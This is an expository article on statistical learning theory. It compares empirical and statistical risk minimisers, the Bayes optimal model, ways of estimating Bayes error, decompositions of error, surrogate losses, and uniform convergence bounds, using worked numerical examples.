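# Empirical and statistical risk minimisation: how close the empirical minimiser comes to the Bayes optimal model, and at what rate

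## Two risks and their minimisers

Empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of statistics and machine learning, means choosing the model that does best on the available data. The learner's real goal is a model that does well on data not yet collected, and pursuing that goal is called statistical risk minimisation. A learner can carry out only the first, and much of statistical learning theory is about how close it comes to the second.

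A data point Z is whatever the learner observes, such as a single number, or an email paired with the label "spam". A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as w. The model class is the set of all models the learner is willing to consider, such as all straight lines, or one neural network design with every possible setting of its weights. A loss function gives a model a penalty, loss(w, Z), for each data point, and the penalty is larger the worse the model does. Squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true answer. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

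Behind the data stands a probability distribution D, which fixes how likely each data point is and which the learner does not know. The statistical risk of a model is its expected loss on a new draw from D:

R(w) = E[loss(w, Z)]

Here E is the expected value, the average over an endless supply of fresh data points. Nobody can compute R without knowing D. What the learner does have is a sample Z_1, ..., Z_n, and so an average over that sample, the empirical risk:

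R-hat(w) = (1/n) × [loss(w, Z_1) + ... + loss(w, Z_n)]

The statistical risk minimiser w* is the model in the class with the lowest R, and the empirical minimiser w-hat is the model in the class with the lowest R-hat. The excess risk of using w-hat instead of w* is R(w-hat) − R(w*), which is never negative. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) calls R the "population risk" and the excess risk "regret". We compare risks rather than the models themselves because several models can tie for the lowest risk, in which case, as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) points out, no amount of data could single out one of them as w*.

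The sample is usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that every data point comes from the same distribution D, which will also produce the new data. Independent means that knowing some of the points doesn't help predict the others.

### Guessing a number

In one of the simplest learning problems, a learner chooses a number w before seeing a random number Z, and its loss is (w − Z)². For example, Z could be how many minutes late a bus arrives, with mean μ = 5 and standard deviation σ = 1, so the variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean, is also 1. The model class is all real numbers, and the model has a single parameter, w.

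The statistical risk takes a line or two of algebra. Write w − Z as (w − μ) + (μ − Z) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because Z is μ on average, and what remains is

R(w) = σ² + (w − μ)²

This is a parabola with its lowest point at w* = μ. The risk there is still 1, because knowing the mean exactly does not remove the scatter of the buses around it. More data cannot reduce this part of the risk, and the excess risk leaves it out.

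The learner does not know μ. For n observed arrivals with sample mean m, the same algebra gives

R-hat(w) = V + (w − m)²

where V is the average squared distance of the observations from m. So this is a parabola of the same shape that sits over the sample mean instead of the true one, and w-hat = m. Taking an average, in other words, is already empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, makes the general point that the least squares method and the maximum likelihood method are both cases of the principle, each with its own loss.

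By the formula for R, the learner's excess risk from using m is (m − μ)², which varies from sample to sample. On average it equals the variance of the sample mean. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. With 100 buses, the expected excess risk is 0.01 and the typical error of the guess is σ/sqrt(n) = 0.1 minutes, or six seconds.

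Now look at the loss on the training sample itself. For any number that the learner fixes in advance, the empirical risk is right on average: at w = 5 it averages exactly 1. But w-hat is not fixed in advance. It comes out of the same sample that then serves to score it, and the score comes out too low. Putting w = μ and w = m into the formula for R-hat gives

R-hat(w*) − R-hat(w-hat) = (μ − m)²

which is the excess risk again. In every single sample, whatever w-hat gains over w* on the training data it loses, to the last decimal, on new data. With n = 100 the expected training risk is thus 0.99 while the expected risk of w-hat on new data is 1.01. (The lower of these two figures is the reason why textbooks divide by n − 1 and not by n when they estimate a variance.)

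| Observations n | Typical error of w-hat | Expected training risk | Expected risk on new data | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.9975 | 1.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 0.0001 |

The exact equality is specific to squared loss and constant guesses, but the gap has the same direction for any loss and class. By definition, w-hat has an empirical risk no higher than that of w*, so its expected training risk is at most R(w*). Its statistical risk is at least R(w*), because w* minimises the statistical risk. In every i.i.d. problem, the training risk of an empirical minimiser is therefore, on average, an optimistic estimate of its statistical risk, by an amount that depends on the problem.

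### The general claim

In the bus example, a formula shows how w-hat relates to w*. Most problems have no such formula, and it is then far from obvious that w-hat approaches w* at all. The general theory began in Moscow in the 1960s. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published the proofs of results that they had drafted in 1966 and announced in a three-page note in 1968. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) calls that note the true beginning of statistical learning theory. Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the sample average for a single event or model approaches its expected value. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out when this happens for an infinite family simultaneously. This matters because a learner picks w-hat after seeing the data and could pick any model in the class.

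Vapnik stated the principle compactly in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991). He complained that the field had plenty of algorithms but no clear account of the problem they were solving. In his account, which is the one given above, the goal is to minimise R over a given set of functions, but D is unknown, so we minimise R-hat instead. He then asked whether R(w-hat) converges to the lowest value of R in the class as the sample grows, in which case the principle is called "consistent", and how fast it converges.

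Work on distributed learning, where M machines hold N samples each, often repeats a short statement of the rate. *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017), a paper on training a model over a network in which some machines may misbehave, gives it as background. Under mild assumptions, the empirical minimiser over all n = MN samples converges to w* with high probability at a rate of O(1/sqrt(MN)), "for a fixed probability of failure and ignoring some log terms". Ten machines with ten bus arrivals each would do as well as one machine with a hundred if they pooled their data. A single machine using only its own ten arrivals would have a typical error of 0.32 minutes instead of 0.1.

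Nearly every phrase in that statement needs a qualification, beginning with the O. Yang and Bajwa define f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there are constants c and n_0 such that f(n) ≤ c × g(n) for every n ≥ n_0. This is an upper bound, and it may be loose. The bus learner's expected excess risk of σ²/n is O(1/n), but it is also O(1/sqrt(n)), since 1/n is no larger than 1/sqrt(n). The notation also leaves out the constant. If the buses had a standard deviation of 10 minutes instead of 1, the rate would be the same, but the excess risk at n = 100 would be 1 instead of 0.01.

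The phrase "with high probability" is needed because a random sample can be unrepresentative. If bus delays follow a bell curve, the excess risk at n = 100 averages 0.01, and it stays below about 0.04 in 95 samples out of 100 and below about 0.07 in 99. Van der Laan distinguishes a stronger and a weaker form of this guarantee. The stronger form gives an explicit bound for every sample size and every failure probability. The weaker form fixes the failure probability, leaves the constant unspecified, and need not hold until the sample exceeds some size, which may be enormous. Without further detail, a rate "for a fixed probability of failure" is a guarantee of the weaker form.

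The log terms and the mild assumptions are easier to see in the theorem that Yang and Bajwa rely on, from 2009. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ O( sqrt( L² B² d log(n) log(d/δ) / n ) )

Here d is the number of parameters, B is the maximum distance they can be from zero, and L is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. With L, B, d and δ fixed and the logarithms dropped, the rate is 1/sqrt(n). The logarithms grow slowly, so they barely affect the rate, but they do change the values. With L, B and d all equal to 1, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.37 rather than 0.1, before multiplying by the hidden constant.

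This theorem bounds a gap in risk, whereas the sentence in *ByRDiE* is about the minimiser. Yang and Bajwa later restate the rate in terms of the gap in statistical risk, which is the form the theorem supports. The distinction matters because quadrupling the number of buses halves the distance between w-hat and w* but cuts the excess risk to a quarter.

The paper's loss includes a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, and its w* minimises the expected loss plus that penalty. If the bus learner added a penalty of 0.05 × w², the minimiser would move from 5 to 4.76, and the learner would converge to 4.76 as the data grew. Under the squared loss without the penalty, w = 4.76 has an excess risk of 0.057, more than five times the average excess risk that comes from having only 100 observations.

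The claim that "w-hat converges to the best model at O(1/sqrt(MN))", as readers usually understand it, depends on five premises.

1. The samples are independent and come from one distribution. Yang and Bajwa assume this across the machines as well as within each one. A hundred arrivals from a single snowy morning would violate it: if the buses are all late together, a hundred of them tell the learner little more than one does.
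2. The loss is convex and bounded. Convex means that the graph of the loss never rises above the straight line between two of its points; bounded means that the loss stays below some constant for all the data and all the parameters in play. The bus problem satisfies only the convex half, because a squared error has no ceiling if delays have none, and its excess risk falls as σ²/n regardless. So the boundedness is something the proof uses, and some problems can do without it.
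3. The number of parameters stays fixed while the number of samples grows. Yang and Bajwa write this into their own convergence theorem, and d sits under the square root in the bound above.
4. Someone has solved the minimisation exactly. For the bus this means adding up and dividing. In general the definition of w-hat, as *Lectures on optimization* remarks, gives no hint of how to compute it, and what a computer returns after a finite number of steps is some other model, with luck a nearby one.
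5. The class contains the Bayes optimal model, the predictor with the lowest statistical risk among all functions, inside the class or not.

The claim in *ByRDiE* does not need the fifth premise, because it concerns w*, which is in the class by definition. The same is true of *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), which also states that the solution converges to w* as MN increases, but gives no rate. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning over attacked networks, does need the premise, because it states that for convex losses the empirical solution "typically converges to the Bayes optimal solution" as the samples grow to infinity. Vapnik's consistency guarantees only that the risk of w-hat converges to the lowest value available in the given set of functions. Van der Laan notes that such a set need not contain the global minimiser, and a convex loss does not ensure that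 it does.

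## The Bayes optimal model and the best model in the class

The Bayes optimal model is the function with the lowest statistical risk under the distribution D, out of all possible functions. Its risk is called the Bayes risk. The risk of the best model in the class, R(w*), may be much higher, so knowing how fast w-hat approaches w* isn't enough to know how close either comes to the Bayes optimal model.

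### The best predictor for each loss

Let each data point consist of an input X, such as the text of an email, and an answer Y, such as 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. A predictor f gives an output f(x) for every input x. If the learner may use any function, it can choose the output for each input separately, so it can minimise the risk by picking, for each x, the output with the lowest expected loss given that x.

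For squared loss, the bus calculation still holds when everything is conditional on x. The expected loss at x is the variance of Y given x plus the squared distance between f(x) and the mean of Y given x. The best output is therefore that mean, E[Y | X = x], and the Bayes risk is the conditional variance averaged over the inputs.

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for models that output a probability p that Y is 1. It is −log p if Y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if Y is 0. If η(x) is the true probability that Y is 1 given x, the expected loss at x is −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p). Its derivative in p is −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = η. So the Bayes optimal model outputs the conditional probability η(x).

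For 0-1 loss, the answer "spam" has expected loss 1 − η and the answer "not spam" has expected loss η. The Bayes optimal model gives the more probable label, so its expected loss at x is the smaller of η and 1 − η. For an email that is spam with probability 0.8, the three losses give the following.

| Loss | Bayes optimal output | Output at η = 0.8 | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Conditional mean of Y | 0.8 | 0.16 |
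| Cross-entropy | Conditional probability that Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0-1 | More probable label | 1 | 0.20 |

A model that put the probability at 0.99 would have a cross-entropy of 0.93 instead of 0.50. Its 0-1 loss would still be 0.20, because that loss depends only on which side of 1/2 the probability falls. The threshold of 1/2 is specific to the plain 0-1 loss. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that must also satisfy a fairness constraint, such as nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. For these classifiers, the optimal threshold moves away from 1/2 by an amount that depends on the group.

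The Bayes optimal model also depends on which inputs the learner has. The bus problem had no input, so "all functions" meant all constants, the class contained the Bayes optimal model, and the Bayes risk was the variance of 1. Now suppose that it rains on one day in five, and that the mean delay is 6.6 minutes on wet days and 4.6 on dry ones. The overall mean is still 5, but a learner who knows the weather has a Bayes risk of 0.36, because the weather accounts for the other 0.64 of the variance.

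Despite its name, the Bayes optimal model has little to do with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing the statistician's belief about an unknown quantity, and updates it with data. Say a passenger believes that the mean delay is 3 minutes, give or take 1, and then records 100 arrivals that average 5.1. The posterior mean, which is the average under the updated belief, counts this prior as one extra observation and comes to (3 + 100 × 5.1)/101 = 5.08. A different prior or a different hundred buses would change this estimate, whereas the Bayes optimal guess is 5 regardless of either. Both minimise an expected loss, but the expectation is over D for the Bayes optimal model and over the statistician's belief for the posterior mean.

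### The Bayes risk on real data

The Bayes risk is above zero unless the input fully determines the answer. Two people can receive the same email and disagree about whether it is spam, and no filter that reads only the text can agree with both. Language models also have a minimum risk above zero, since several words can plausibly come next. On real data nobody knows η(x), and datasets usually have only one label per input, so we can't tell from the label how much people would disagree about that input.

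One old way around this uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data its error is at most twice the Bayes error (the Bayes risk under 0-1 loss), as *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts. Half of its error rate is therefore a lower bound on the Bayes error, but only in the limit of unlimited data.

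A newer approach estimates the Bayes error from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Since the Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), a researcher who has soft labels for a sample of inputs can take the smaller of the two probabilities for each input and average them, without training a model or looking at the inputs. Ishida and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, applied this to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They collected several human labels for each test picture, grouped the ten categories into two, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.478%. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had an error of 3.852% on labels drawn from the same annotators. If the estimate is right, about nine tenths of the network's errors were unavoidable.

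They also estimated the Bayes error of predicting whether a paper would be accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, from its reviewers' scores. It was 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022, the highest of the seven years. The estimate treats each decision as random, with a probability of acceptance that depends only on the paper's average score. If the committee knows something that the scores don't show, a predictor that also had this information could make fewer errors, as with the weather and the bus.

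On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, the method gave an impossible result. A Vision Transformer, a more powerful image network, had a test error below the estimated Bayes error for all four ways of splitting the ten categories in two. Overfitting to the test set did not explain this, because the error was also below the estimate on a fresh test set. The likelier cause is that the soft labels came from people who looked at the shrunken 32 × 32 images, while the original labels came from a search for the full-size pictures. The small images are harder to recognise, so the annotators disagreed more, and the estimated Bayes error was for a harder task than the one the network was tested on.

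*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) fixes two weaknesses of the method. The first comes from having few annotators. If people are evenly split on an image, its unavoidable error is 0.5, but among 50 annotators the minority will on average be only about 44%. The estimate is therefore too low, and with one annotator per image it would always be zero. For CIFAR-10, with about 50 annotators per image, the earlier theory allowed a bias as large as 0.557, which is too large to guarantee anything. The new bound is 0.00276, over 200 times tighter. It is still about five times the Vision Transformer's error rate of 0.0005, so the bound alone can't establish whether the network has reached the lowest possible error on this dataset.

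The other weakness is distortion, as with the shrunken images. Correcting it requires only that the soft labels put the inputs in the right order and that each input also has one ordinary label. The method, isotonic calibration, sorts the inputs by soft label and then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels in squared error. The error of the resulting estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/3). Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If two equally common classes never overlap and every input has the soft label 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated because half of the inputs are positive. But they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true error is zero.

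Ushio and colleagues checked such estimates without knowing the true Bayes error by using FeeBee, a test that replaces a share ρ of the labels with coin flips. This raises the Bayes error to ρ/2 plus (1 − ρ) times its old value. The old value lies between zero and the error of the best known classifier, which gives a range for each ρ that a good estimator should stay inside. Isotonic calibration fell outside the range by an average of 0.0001 to 0.003 on six real datasets. Beta calibration, a popular alternative, missed it by 0.088 on Fashion-MNIST.

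Jeong, Cardone and Dytso extended the method from two classes to many. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended it beyond the error rate to measures that suit unbalanced data, where a classifier that always predicts the common class has a low error rate without telling the classes apart. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the error is irreducible on GoEmotions, a set of online comments that people labelled with emotions.

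A model's test accuracy can still exceed the Bayes accuracy by luck. If ten emails are each spam with probability 0.8, always answering "spam" is optimal and has an expected accuracy of 80%, but it gets all ten right about one time in nine. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this by scoring each prediction against the exact class probability, so no model can score above the Bayes accuracy.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

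Write R_B for the Bayes risk and w_T for the model that a computer returns after T steps of training. The gap between them splits into three parts:

R(w_T) − R_B = [R(w*) − R_B] + [R(w-hat) − R(w*)] + [R(w_T) − R(w-hat)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from limiting the class of models. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that this error depends on D and on the class but not on the training data. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample and equals the excess risk of w-hat from the previous section. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from stopping the computation before it finishes.

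Neither the approximation error nor the estimation error can be negative, but the optimisation error can. Suppose the sample mean of the buses is 5.1, and an algorithm that started from 4 stops at 5.02, before reaching w-hat. Its estimate is closer to the true mean of 5 than w-hat is, so its optimisation error is negative.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use a slightly different accounting, in which the optimisation error is the gap in empirical risk, R-hat(w_T) − R-hat(w-hat), and so never falls below zero. Let Δ be the largest difference between R and R-hat over all the models in the class. Going from R to R-hat at w_T costs at most Δ. On the training sample, w_T is worse than w-hat by the optimisation error, and w-hat is no worse than w*. Going back from R-hat to R at w* costs at most Δ again. Together,

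R(w_T) − R_B ≤ approximation error + 2Δ + optimisation error

More data shrinks Δ. It does nothing for the approximation error, and the optimisation error is a matter of computing effort.

A small example shows what this means in practice. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let Y be x² plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the learner fit a straight line, a + bx, by least squares. The Bayes optimal model is the parabola x², and the Bayes risk is 1. The best line is flat. Since x² is symmetric around zero, a slope in either direction only does harm, and the best constant is the average of x², which is 1/3. The approximation error is the average of (x² − 1/3)², which works out as

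E[x⁴] − (1/3)² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

The estimation error is about 2.23/n for large n. The line's risk is about 0.111 above the Bayes risk at n = 100 and 0.0891 above it at n = 10,000, and the gap barely changes after that. The samples are independent, the loss is convex in a and b, the class has two parameters, and least squares has an exact solution, but w-hat still converges to a flat line at 1/3. This is a counterexample to the statement in *RESIST* that for convex losses the empirical solution typically converges to the Bayes optimal one, unless "typically" is meant to cover only classes that contain the Bayes optimal model.

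Statisticians call such a class misspecified. In a misspecified class, w* depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x were uniform on [0, 1] instead, the best line would be x − 1/6 and the approximation error 1/180, sixteen times smaller. The relation between x and Y would be unchanged, so the Bayes optimal model would still be x². But a model trained on the wider interval and then used only on inputs from [0, 1] would still predict 1/3, with an average squared error of 4/45 against the parabola, compared with 1/180 for the best line on [0, 1].

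The example also shows why people estimate Bayes risks. With plenty of data, the training risk is 1.089, and we can't tell from that number alone whether 0.089 of it comes from a poor model class or all of it is noise.

### Classes that grow with the sample

Enlarging the class by adding x² as a third term brings the Bayes optimal model into it, and the gap becomes about 3/n. But this only works if we guess the right term. A learner who knows nothing about the shape of the curve can instead enlarge the class as the sample grows, so that the approximation error falls too.

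Histogram regression is the simplest such method. Cut [−1, 1] into K bins of equal width, and within each bin predict the average of the observed answers. The approximation error comes from treating the curve as flat inside a bin. Over a narrow bin of width 2/K, the parabola is nearly a straight piece with slope 2x, so its variance inside the bin is about (2x)² × (2/K)²/12. Averaged over x, this is 4/(9K²). The estimation error comes from the noise. Each bin is a bus problem of its own with about n/K observations, which gives an error of K/n. The total gap to the Bayes risk is roughly

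4/(9K²) + K/n

Adding bins shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = (8n/9)^(1/3), or about 0.96 n^(1/3). With that choice both terms are of order n^(-2/3).

| Observations n | Gap of the line | Bins K | Gap of the histogram | Gap of the parabola class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.111 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
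| 10,000 | 0.089 | 22 | 0.0031 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.089 | 100 | 0.00014 | 0.000003 |

So the histogram approaches the Bayes optimal model, though more slowly than a learner that knew the form of the curve would. These figures are averages over the inputs, and the error in a particular bin can be larger. Van der Laan puts the largest squared error among the K bin averages at order K log K / n, compared with K/n for a typical one.

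With d inputs instead of one, K intervals along each input make K^d cells, each with about n/K^d observations. The gap is then of order 1/K² + K^d/n. The two terms balance when K is about n^(1/(2+d)), and the gap is of order n^(-2/(2+d)). For two inputs this is 1/sqrt(n), so halving the gap takes four times the data. For ten inputs it is n^(-1/6), and halving the gap takes 64 times the data. For a hundred inputs the factor is 2^51, or about two million billion. Statisticians call this growth in the data required the curse of dimensionality.

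The error shrinks faster when the Bayes optimal model is smoother. Jiao and colleagues give the general exponent for regression as 2β/(2β + d), where β measures smoothness and is roughly the number of derivatives of the Bayes optimal model. For β = 1, a curve of limited steepness, this is the histogram rate. Neural networks whose size grows suitably with n reach the general exponent, up to logarithmic factors, if the noise is bounded and training finds the exact empirical minimiser. No method can improve on this exponent in the worst case over all functions of a given smoothness.

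If a fixed class doesn't contain the Bayes optimal model, the gap between the empirical minimiser's risk and the Bayes risk levels off at the approximation error. If the class does contain it, the gap shrinks at the rate of the estimation error. For a growing class under squared loss, the rate is n^(-2β/(2β + d)), which matches 1/sqrt(n) exactly when β = d/2. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so this theory alone would guarantee a rate of 1/sqrt(n) only if the Bayes optimal model had about 392 derivatives.

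The formula describes a worst case that assumes no structure in the data beyond smoothness, and nobody believes that image classification is that hard. Under some other assumptions, the exponent in the rate does not depend on the number of inputs. Jiao and colleagues cite a classical result of Barron's for functions that satisfy a condition on their Fourier transform. For these functions, the root-mean-square approximation error of a network with one hidden layer falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons, whatever the number of inputs. But some assumption is necessary, because a theorem that goes back to Devroye (1982) shows that for every classification method and every rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method converges more slowly.

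### Minimising one loss to lower another

So far the learner has minimised the loss used to evaluate it, which is rarely possible in classification. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope gives an algorithm no direction to follow. Learners instead minimise a convex substitute called a surrogate loss. The most common one is logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for a model that outputs the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p.

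Zhang (2004) and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed that a model close to the lowest possible logistic risk is also close to the lowest possible error rate. If its logistic risk is within e of the Bayes logistic risk, its error rate is within sqrt(2e) of the Bayes error. To prove this, suppose the model predicts probability p at an input where the true probability is η. By Pinsker's inequality, the extra logistic loss there is at least 2(η − p)². The extra 0-1 loss is zero unless p and η lie on opposite sides of 1/2, in which case it is |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − p|. So at every input, the square of the extra 0-1 loss is at most twice the extra logistic loss. The bound follows by averaging over the inputs, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

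Because of the square root, the excess logistic risk e must be 0.00005 or less to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the Bayes error. If e falls as 1/n, the bound guarantees only that the error rate approaches the Bayes error at a rate of 1/sqrt(n), and if e falls as 1/sqrt(n), the guaranteed rate is only n^(-1/4). The bound for the hinge loss, which penalises a score in proportion to how far it falls short of a safety margin, has no square root. The excess hinge risk of any measurable function is at least its excess 0-1 risk, according to the comparison theorem that *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* builds on.

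The results above measure e against the best of all functions. In a fixed class, e cannot fall below the approximation error, and the guarantee can become worthless. Suppose there is a single input x and the models have the score w × x, where a positive score means label 1. Nine tenths of the data have x = 1 and label 1, and the remaining tenth have x = 10 and label 0. Any positive w gets the first group right and has an error rate of 10%. But at w = 0, the gradient of the logistic loss weights each group by its size times x, so the large group pulls w up by 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the small group pulls it down by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The minimiser is therefore negative, at w = −0.018, and has an error rate of 90%.

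This learner has unlimited data and has solved its convex problem exactly, yet its error rate would be much lower if it reversed all its predictions. Its logistic risk is 0.693, while the Bayes logistic risk is zero. The bound on its error rate is sqrt(2 × 0.693) = 1.18, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Adding an intercept would fix this example, since the model could then separate 1 from 10, but the problem returns with a third group of inputs.

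H-consistency bounds, which Awasthi, Mao, Mohri, Zhong and colleagues have developed since 2022, are guarantees specific to a model class, usually written H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes them as upper bounds on the estimation error in the target loss, here the 0-1 loss, in terms of the estimation error in the surrogate. Both errors are now measured against the best model in the class, a benchmark that empirical risk minimisation could approach. Each side of the bound also includes a correction, the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest risk that any single model in the class achieves and the lowest average risk if the learner could pick a different model from the class for every input.

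In the example, choosing w separately for each input would bring the logistic risk arbitrarily close to zero, with a large positive w at x = 1 and a large negative one at x = 10. So the gap is 0.693, the same as the approximation error, and the H-consistency bound is no better than the old one. If the class only allows w between −1 and 1, choosing it separately for each input still leaves a logistic risk of 0.28, so the gap falls to 0.41 while the approximation error stays at 0.693. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) likewise notes that the gap never exceeds the approximation error and is generally finer.

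An H-consistency bound is therefore useful when the surrogate's gap is zero or small, but not when the surrogate and the class are badly matched. When the gap is small, lowering the surrogate risk within the class drives the error rate towards the lowest in the class, even for a restricted class, which the older theorem did not guarantee. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves such bounds for binary and multiclass classification, and for adversarially perturbed inputs when the models are linear or networks with one hidden layer. To avoid the square root, *Linear-Core Surrogates* uses surrogate losses that are smooth like the logistic loss and have a linear bound like the hinge loss.

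## Why the empirical minimiser converges to the statistical one

The law of large numbers seems to explain why the empirical minimiser converges to the statistical one. For any fixed model w, the empirical risk R-hat(w) is an average of n independent draws of loss(w, Z), so it approaches the expected loss R(w) as n grows. If R-hat and R agree at every w in the limit, their lowest points should agree too.

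The problem, as with the bus learner's training risk, is that w-hat depends on the sample. The law applies to each fixed model, such as w*, but the lecture notes *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) point out that this is not enough for empirical risk minimisation. In van der Laan's terms, R-hat(w-hat) has two sources of randomness, the data points and the function that the learner averages over them.

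Suppose a learner must choose among 1,001 spam filters and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled emails. A thousand of them answer by flipping a coin, and the last has a true error rate of 40%. On 100 emails, a coin-flipping filter makes about 50 errors, but the luckiest of the thousand typically makes about 34. The working filter makes about 40, so the learner usually picks a coin flipper with a training error of about 34% and a true error of 50%. On 10,000 emails, the luckiest coin flipper has a training error of about 48%, so the learner picks the working filter.

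More data solves that problem, but not every problem of this kind. In an example from *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the label is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The learner stores all the training pairs in a lookup table, which returns the stored label for a stored input and 1 for any other input. The table's empirical risk is 0, the lowest possible, so it is an empirical minimiser. But a new input practically never matches a stored one, so the table returns 1 and is wrong half the time. Its risk is therefore 1/2 for any n.

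The correct rule also has zero empirical risk here, so the learner might pick it by chance from among the tied models. But if a random tenth of the labels are wrong and the class consists of the correct rule and all such tables, the correct rule has an empirical risk of about 0.1 while the table still has 0. The learner then picks the table every time, with an excess risk of 0.4.

*Learning by Compression* (2026) gives a geometric example in which the empirical minimiser does not converge to the statistical one. The model is a region of the plane that should contain the next point, and the loss is 1 if the point falls outside. The learner uses the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region containing every sample point, so its empirical risk is always 0. If the points are uniform on a circle, the hull touches the circle only at the sample points, so its risk is 1 however large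 the sample. The full disc, which is also convex, has a risk of 0. The paper estimates the risk from the share of sample points needed to reconstruct the model. On the circle every sample point is a corner of the hull, so this share is 1, which equals the hull's true risk.

### Uniform convergence

The coin-flipping filters and the lookup table both mislead the learner because their empirical risk is far below their statistical risk. To prevent this, it would be enough for R-hat to be close to R at every model in the class at once, because then it would be close at w-hat, whichever model that is. As before, let Δ be the largest difference between R-hat and R over the class. Uniform convergence means that Δ goes to zero as n grows.

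The bound from the previous section then does the rest. It allows one Δ for the gap between the two risks at w*, where the ordinary law of large numbers would be enough, and one for the gap at w-hat, which is the dangerous one and equals 1/2 for the lookup table. With no optimisation error, and with w* as the comparison, the bound becomes

R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ 2Δ

It remains to show that Δ is small. For a single fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading sample:

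P( |R-hat(w) − R(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Now let the class have K models. The probability that at least one of them is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, which is 2K exp(−2nε²). This step, known as the union bound, does not require the errors of different models to be independent. They aren't, since the learner scores all K models on the same sample. Setting 2K exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound on Δ, and doubling it gives

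R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ 2 × sqrt( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With K = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6 and the bound at n = 10,000 is 0.046.

| Samples n | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0046 | 0.0059 |

So the 1/sqrt(n) rate follows from independent samples, bounded losses and a finite class alone. The bound does not depend on the distribution D, and it depends on the models only through the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand models to a million raises it by less than a third. It is an upper bound, and some problems converge faster, as the bus learner's σ²/n shows.

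For 1,000 models and 100 samples, the bound on Δ alone is 0.23. The luckiest of the coin-flipping filters was off by about 0.16, so the bound is roughly the right size, and for such a class it could not be much smaller.

### From a finite class to a continuous one

A class with a continuous parameter has infinitely many models, so K is infinite and the bound is useless. But models with nearly equal parameters usually have nearly equal losses, so a covering argument can bound the whole class using a finite number of models.

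Assume that the loss is Lipschitz with constant L. Choose a finite set of centres such that every w in the class is within a distance r of one of them. Moving from w to its nearest centre changes R by at most Lr, and it changes R-hat by at most Lr too. The gap between them at w is therefore at most the gap at the centre plus 2Lr. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound handle the centres, so

Δ ≤ (largest gap at a centre) + 2Lr

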